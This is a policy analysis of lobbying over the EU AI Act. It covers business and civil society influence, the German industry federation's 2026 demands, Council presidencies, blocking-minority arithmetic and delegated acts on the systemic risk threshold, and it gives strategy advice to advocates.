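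Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) found that citizen groups were more successful than business actors on 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. They interviewed Commission officials about 112 disputed points and the positions of 1,043 companies, associations and campaign groups, then checked whether the outcome had moved from the existing law towards what each group wanted. By this measure, 65% of citizen groups won and 12% lost, while 39% of business actors won and 44% lost.

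One explanation for citizen groups' influence is that they had allies in the Commission and the Parliament. Most proposals in the years studied protected consumers or the environment, and both institutions usually supported them. Business mostly defended the old, lighter rules, often without an ally in either.

The measure itself also puts defenders at a disadvantage. In its simplest form, a group's score is the distance from its ideal to the old law, minus the distance from its ideal to the new one. Suppose that 0 means no rules and 100 means very strict rules, and that a new law moves the EU from 0 to 60:

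Business, which wants 0: 0 − 60 = −60

Citizen groups, which want 100: 100 − 40 = +60

A group that favors the existing law can never score above zero, even if it blocks the proposal completely. Companies had been in that position before, but in 2026 campaigners were, because the AI Act was the existing law and companies wanted to loosen it. The Commission, previously the campaigners' ally, had written the proposal. The 2015 result is therefore a poor forecast for the current disputes, though it does undermine the idea that companies always get their way in Brussels.

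In a comment on the article, a former lobbyist raised another problem. Companies often ask for more than they expect to get, so they may be satisfied with an apparent defeat, and they have no reason to boast about it.

The longer paper, *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), adds that business can still protect its interests when few groups oppose it or when the Parliament has little say. This matters for AI because officials and experts now settle many of the details without the Parliament.

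### What companies asked for and what they got

Ruohonen (2019), in *David and Goliath*, searched the EU's lobbying register for organisations that declared an interest in privacy. The average business group had only slightly more money and staff than the average civil society group, but business groups had vastly more in total. Business groups also had more ties to one another. The figures are self-reported and don't measure what the lobbying achieved.

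*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 replies to a 2020 Commission consultation. Companies, campaign groups, unions and research institutes all accepted some binding rules. Companies worried less about AI and wanted lighter rules than the other groups, and the gap was wider in countries with strong commercial AI sectors. The study measured preferences, not influence, but it suggests that governments of countries with few AI companies hear less opposition to strict rules at home.

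In a master's thesis, Padeiro examines how Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied the Council over the AI Act, and stresses that lobbying is central to EU lawmaking. But a record of this lobbying cannot show what governments would have done without it.

The German lobby register allows a more direct comparison because it contains interest groups' position papers. The BDI (2025), the main federation of German industry, set out its wishes on 15 July 2025, three months before the German government sent its own paper to Brussels.

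| BDI, July 2025 | German government, October 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules by at least 24 months | Delay them by a year | 16 months for stand-alone systems, 12 for AI in products |
| Take all products with their own safety laws out of the Act's direct scope | Use the same definitions in the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation | Machinery only |
| Delay the duties for general-purpose models by 24 months | Not among the main demands | No delay |
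| Revise the thresholds for systemic risk | Judge systemic risk by more than computing power | Not in published summaries of the deal |

The BDI got part of what it wanted on the first two points and apparently nothing on the others. Even the delay is weak evidence of its influence, because the technical standards were late and most governments wanted more time anyway. Germany's federal government has written that, with German industry in mind, it consistently pressed the EU institutions for more ambitious changes that would not lower the Act's level of protection.

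Advocates could use the register as an early warning. The BDI asked for industrial products to be taken out of the AI Act nine months before Chancellor Merz promised something similar in Hanover.

### Seven places to try

| Point of effort | Who decides | When it is open |
|---|---|---|
| Commission drafting | The Commission | Before a proposal; at present, during the review of EU technology laws known as the Digital Fitness Check |
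| Ministries in the capitals | The responsible ministries, or the head of government if they disagree | Until the government fixes its position |
| Council presidency | Lithuania and Greece in 2027, Italy and Latvia in 2028 | From a few months before each six-month term |
| Parliament | Lead negotiators and the plenary | Now, for the data omnibus; its position is due in February 2027 |
| Small and mid-sized states | Their ministers and ambassadors | Whenever the Council agrees or revises a mandate |
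| Systemic risk threshold | The Commission, unless 20 governments or 361 members of the Parliament object | At any time |
| Code of practice, standards and enforcement | The AI Office and the standards bodies | Continuously |

The Commission matters most to people who want new duties, because it writes the proposals. Its ideas can survive opposition from the EU's three largest governments, as the two tiers for AI models did after the Commission suggested them in October 2023. Ruohonen describes the consultation stage as the core period for lobbying. For the GDPR, that stage lasted from 2009 to 2012.

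The Commission is much harder to influence once a draft exists. *What's Driving the EU's AI Act Shake-Up?* (Besliu, 2025) reports that on 13 November 2025, more than 120 civil society groups called on the Commission to halt the omnibus package. The draft had already leaked, and the Commission published the proposal six days later.

National ministries are a good target for advocates while they still disagree with each other. In January 2024 the German ministries led by Social Democrats and Greens supported the AI Act, while the liberal digital minister resisted. Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024) reported that the Chancellery had stepped in and that other governments were waiting for Germany, so a few officials in Berlin were deciding whether the law would pass. The dispute over scanning private messages in October 2025 was similar, and public pressure on the governing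 parties probably helped keep Germany opposed.

The Social Democrats' letter of April 2026 on industrial AI came too late, because Merz had already committed himself in public.

Governments can move a long way from their opening positions. Besliu reports that in November 2025 Denmark wanted a sweeping overhaul of the EU's digital rules, while Germany warned against altering the AI Act's basic structure. By April 2026 Germany wanted to move industrial products out of the Act's direct scope, and Denmark, Slovenia and Spain had written the main paper opposing this. Denmark may not have seen this as a contradiction, since it still wanted simpler procedures. But advocates who had written Denmark off in November would have missed one of the Act's most useful defenders.

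### What a presidency can and cannot do

The registration duty is the best example of a presidency helping campaigners. Under the AI Act, a company that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules must still enter it in an EU database. The Commission proposed to drop this duty. According to EDRi, the network of European digital rights groups, 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals wrote to members of the Parliament, governments and the Commission to defend the duty.

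A Council of the EU paper shows that the Cypriot presidency's compromise text restored the duty but deleted two of the items that companies would have to enter. The final law kept the duty. EDRi complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the shorter entries will make AI systems harder to track across countries. Campaigners won most of what they asked for, but their letter may have made no difference, because most governments also wanted the duty back.

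In April, the same presidency raised the option of moving machinery. Advocates can give a presidency wording and arguments, but they shouldn't expect it to hold a position that other governments have abandoned.

Lithuania will probably lead the trilogues on the data omnibus. The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring start on 2 December 2027, during the Greek presidency. If companies ask for another delay, it would have to pass under the Lithuanian or Greek presidency. Greece and Latvia, which takes over in July 2028, were among the ten opponents of the machinery transfer. Italy, which holds the presidency between them, supported it. The presidency is supposed to set aside its own government's preferences, but it still chooses what to schedule and what to leave for its successor.

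### The Parliament is no longer a safe ally

Campaigners used to rely on the Parliament to make laws stricter, and it did so for foundation models in 2023. But support for stricter rules came mainly from left-leaning groups. In a count of 2,179 GDPR amendments that Ruohonen reproduces, those from the left, the Social Democrats and the Greens mostly strengthened privacy, while those from the other groups mostly weakened it.

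In 2026 the groups on the centre and right had enough votes to write the Parliament's position on industrial AI. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, saw the logic of reducing overlaps but warned that moving AI rules into product laws could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying", according to IAPP's *AI Act Omnibus*. The Parliament adopted the transfer, although more than 40 civil society organisations had made the same objection.

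Advocates of strict rules would probably gain more by winning over a few liberal or centre-right members of the European Parliament than by getting another speech from a Green member. Some governments can also help them there. Perarnaud notes that governments differ widely in their ability to reach members, and he expects those with regular channels to do better.

### Three more governments in April 2026

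Defending an existing rule is easier than getting a new one adopted. To remove a rule from the AI Act, its opponents need a Commission proposal that reopens the law, a qualified majority in the Council and a majority in the Parliament. Its defenders can keep the rule by preventing any one of these.

The machinery transfer shows how close defenders can come. The ten opponents of April 2026 held 29.21% of the EU's population, and Poland alone would have completed a blocking minority. With the figures in the Council of the EU's decision for 2026, so would three mid-sized governments together:

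29.21% + 2.63% (Belgium) + 2.34% (Sweden) + 1.24% (Finland) = 35.42%

The populations of the three additional states did not matter, because they brought the group from ten states to thirteen, and any thirteen can block. Estonia, Luxembourg and Malta would have done as well. Two additional states would have been enough only if one of them was Germany, France, Italy or Poland, since the next two largest, Belgium and Czechia, would have brought the group to only 34.26% of the EU's population.

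If Hungary is counted as an opponent, as it was in Agence Europe's *European Commission confident of agreement between EU Council and European Parliament* in May, the opponents needed only two more governments. Belgium and Luxembourg look more promising than Sweden or Finland. Luxembourg's minister had called for rigorous enforcement of existing laws, while Sweden's prime minister had wanted to pause the AI Act and Finland was mainly worried about losing time. No published document shows that anybody tried to recruit these governments, or what they would have wanted in return.

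A blocking minority might still have given way, because nearly every government wanted the delay that was part of the same law. Estonia had shown on platform work how quickly a small state with little at stake can leave a group. But the Parliament's centre-right was under pressure too. VDMA, the machinery makers' association, wrote in its comments on the presidency's proposal that lawmakers should keep the original provisions rather than agree on a halfway solution. If the centre-right had been holding out for manufacturers, this gave it a reason to settle for less.

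Defenders would have had a much stronger position if the delay had been a separate law, because ten governments could have voted for it and taken longer to negotiate on machinery. The EU split a package this way in April 2025, when it postponed companies' sustainability reporting before negotiating the content of the rules. Anyone who expects another omnibus should ask for this split at the beginning, while it still looks like a procedural detail.

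The Commission could have done even more than three extra governments. It opposed the transfer in early April, and if it had kept to that position, the Council would have needed unanimity, so any one of the ten could have stopped the machinery clause. But the Commission gave way in the trilogue. Advocates who focus on counting governments may overlook its role because it does not appear in vote tables.

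### The threshold for systemic risk

Once a law is in force, the voting rule can favour strict regulation. The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations by delegated act and add other criteria for deciding which models pose systemic risk. It must consult national experts first. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.

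The rule that protected the taxonomy acts applies here too, so a lower threshold would take effect if eight governments supported it or abstained. The taxonomy judgment suggests that the EU's courts would accept such a decision.

The same rule would protect a decision to raise the threshold. The BDI has asked for a revision, and the German government wants criteria other than computing power. If the Commission agreed with them, advocates of strict rules would need 20 governments to block the change, and the opponents of nuclear power never came near that number. The rule favours whoever persuades the Commission, so advocates should settle on the criteria they want before the Commission starts to draft.

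The taxonomy also shows that governments can influence a delegated act even when they have no realistic chance of vetoing it. Ten of them delayed the first act in 2021 by complaining. An act that brought a French or German developer into the top tier would probably draw similar complaints and delays.

The 2026 revision created more decisions of this kind, on machinery and on overlaps with the other product laws. VDMA had asked for delegated acts on the overlaps because it believed the Council had little power over implementing acts. The Council itself does have little power over them, but a committee of national officials votes on them, which would have given sceptical governments more opportunity to resist.

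### The code, the standards and the AI Office

The code of practice is attractive to AI safety groups because the people who write the detailed rules for AI models often need technical help that few organisations can give. Its safety chapter restored much of the outside evaluation that governments had dropped from the Act in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta attacked an early draft as "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and concludes that large technology companies succeeded in weakening the code. Yet Meta refused to sign the final version, so it can't have got everything it wanted.

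Members of the Parliament also intervened while the experts were drafting the code. Meyer (2025) reported their warning in March 2025 in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. They had no vote on the code and could only complain in public. Dür and his colleagues found that companies do best in this situation. Advocates may choose to work on the code because it is technical and quiet, but companies have the same reasons to like it and more staff to send.

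Technical standards are harder still to influence. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain point out in their non-paper that a company in any sector could use the standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing for high-risk systems, and that the draft on quality management had reached the public enquiry stage, when outsiders can comment. A single sentence in such a standard may affect thousands of products. According to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an unsigned web article based on research by Corporate Europe Observatory, CEN and CENELEC did not disclose who sits on their AI committee, and their code of conduct keeps participants' identities secret. The article adds that governments and the Parliament can challenge a finished standard, but this is slower than having an expert fix the draft.

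The AI Office decides whether these documents have consequences. In November 2025 it still had no head for its safety unit and no chief scientific adviser, and Besliu reports that observers blamed low salaries and slow recruitment. The Office has since grown, but the extra posts it wants still depend on the EU budget. For an organisation that cares about the most capable models, a few good evaluators in the Office may matter more than a new article in the law. But the Office belongs to the Commission, and Besliu quotes the Green MEP Alexandra Geese's worry that it is not independent enough of the Commission's wider political agenda.

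### Brussels or the capitals?

Few campaigners can afford to work in all 27 member states, so they have to choose where to focus. Brussels is the better place to win new rules, since the Commission drafts them there and a small team can follow both the Parliament and the Council's working parties. Ruohonen cites research on the value of a permanent presence there, but notes that a lobby may also need a member state as its patron.

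The capitals matter more for defence. Germany is difficult but indispensable when its ministries are divided. Poland is large enough to complete many blocking minorities and doesn't consistently side with either camp. Tallberg and colleagues' finding that firms and campaigners disagree less in countries with small AI industries gives some reason to add those countries. A group with money for three offices outside Brussels might do better in Berlin, Warsaw and the capital of the next presidency than in three large western countries that already attract many lobbyists. This advice rests on a few cases, and a change of government could make it outdated.

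### New law or enforcement?

Some advocates want new legislation to fill gaps in the AI Act, including on liability. In 2022 the Commission proposed rules that would have made it easier for victims to claim compensation for harm caused by AI, but it withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split in the Parliament over bringing them back. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The BDI, the German industry federation, had wanted the proposal stopped, so a new attempt would face organised opposition.

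Others would rather enforce the AI Act as it stands. In late 2025 the Dutch government preferred clearer enforcement to longer deadlines. This view makes good tactical sense at present, because the governments and parties that loosened the Act in 2026 would also negotiate any new proposal. Reopening the law to add a duty also lets others try to remove existing ones. Spain did, however, get a ban on sexual deepfake tools added to an omnibus meant to simplify the Act.

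The cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on the exemption for research. If the Commission loses on those grounds, better staffing will not help, because it cannot enforce the law against exempt conduct. It makes sense for advocates to wait for the outcome of those cases before asking for a new law on models. The cases would show which wording needs to change, and a legal defeat after a real incident would be a stronger argument for a new law than a hypothetical gap.

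### Broad alliances or a narrow focus?

Consumer groups, doctors, hospitals and unions defended parts of the AI Act in 2026. In April, HOPE (2026), the European hospital federation, published a joint letter urging legislators to keep the Act's rules for products intact. BEUC's *Preserving the scope of the AI Act* (2026) warned of immediate harm to patients and children. Legislators kept medical devices and toys in the Act but removed machinery.

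Well-organised defenders may be part of the reason some products survived, but Germany had also narrowed its request to industrial products, and a separate revision of medical device law gave negotiators a reason to leave that sector alone. Companies build alliances too. In the same weeks, the software association BSA published a joint industry statement asking for a highly ambitious text.

The campaigners' record suggests that specific requests do better than general ones. More than 120 groups asked the Commission to halt the whole package and failed. The 60 signatories who defended one registration duty got it back in a weaker form. EDRi made both kinds of request. It wanted the omnibus rejected, but it also listed improvements in case that failed, and it later counted as a success that the Act's list of products had not been moved as a whole. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because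 a general demand is harder to grant, but adding a fallback request has little downside.

AI safety groups worried mainly about catastrophic accidents or loss of control would have fewer opponents in Europe if they focused on the model rules and stayed out of most of these disputes. Only a few companies have models above the systemic risk threshold, and most of them are American. The BDI asked for a two-year delay of the model rules and did not get one, but manufacturers fought much harder over the rules for their own products.

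AI safety advocates who focus only on model evaluations and thresholds have few allies. Hospital federations are unlikely to write to ministers about a threshold of 10^25 operations, and the small states that could complete a blocking minority face no demand for one from their voters. A workable compromise is to support the wider coalition when somebody proposes to reopen the AI Act, and to work separately on evaluations and thresholds the rest of the time. Firms that build products on other companies' models could be useful partners in that separate work, because they bear the cost when a developer hides a fault. The Act also gives these firms, but not campaign groups, a formal right to complain to the AI Office about the developer.

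### Do companies settle the matter anyway?

Corporate Europe Observatory believes that Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" on the model rules by using their access to the French and German governments. Its report *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) also blames years of pressure by American companies, experts they funded and a late intervention by the US government for weakening the Act. The documents the group obtained are good evidence that this lobbying took place, and campaigners who ignore it will misjudge their chances.

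These cases are weaker evidence that companies decide the result. The three governments that took up Mistral's and Aleph Alpha's arguments still lost their main demand, and half of the items on the BDI's list were not adopted. Companies also disagreed with each other. VDMA preferred the old rules to a compromise that other industry groups might have accepted, and Microsoft had been willing to accept duties for the strongest models, but Google opposed such duties.

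For months, companies failed to get the article on AI training they wanted in the data omnibus. In *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Hungarian IT association IVSZ and its partners complained that a Council draft had reduced the article to a recital, which gives companies less legal certainty. The October mandate restored the article. The companies had been asking for it all along, so their lobbying alone doesn't explain the timing.
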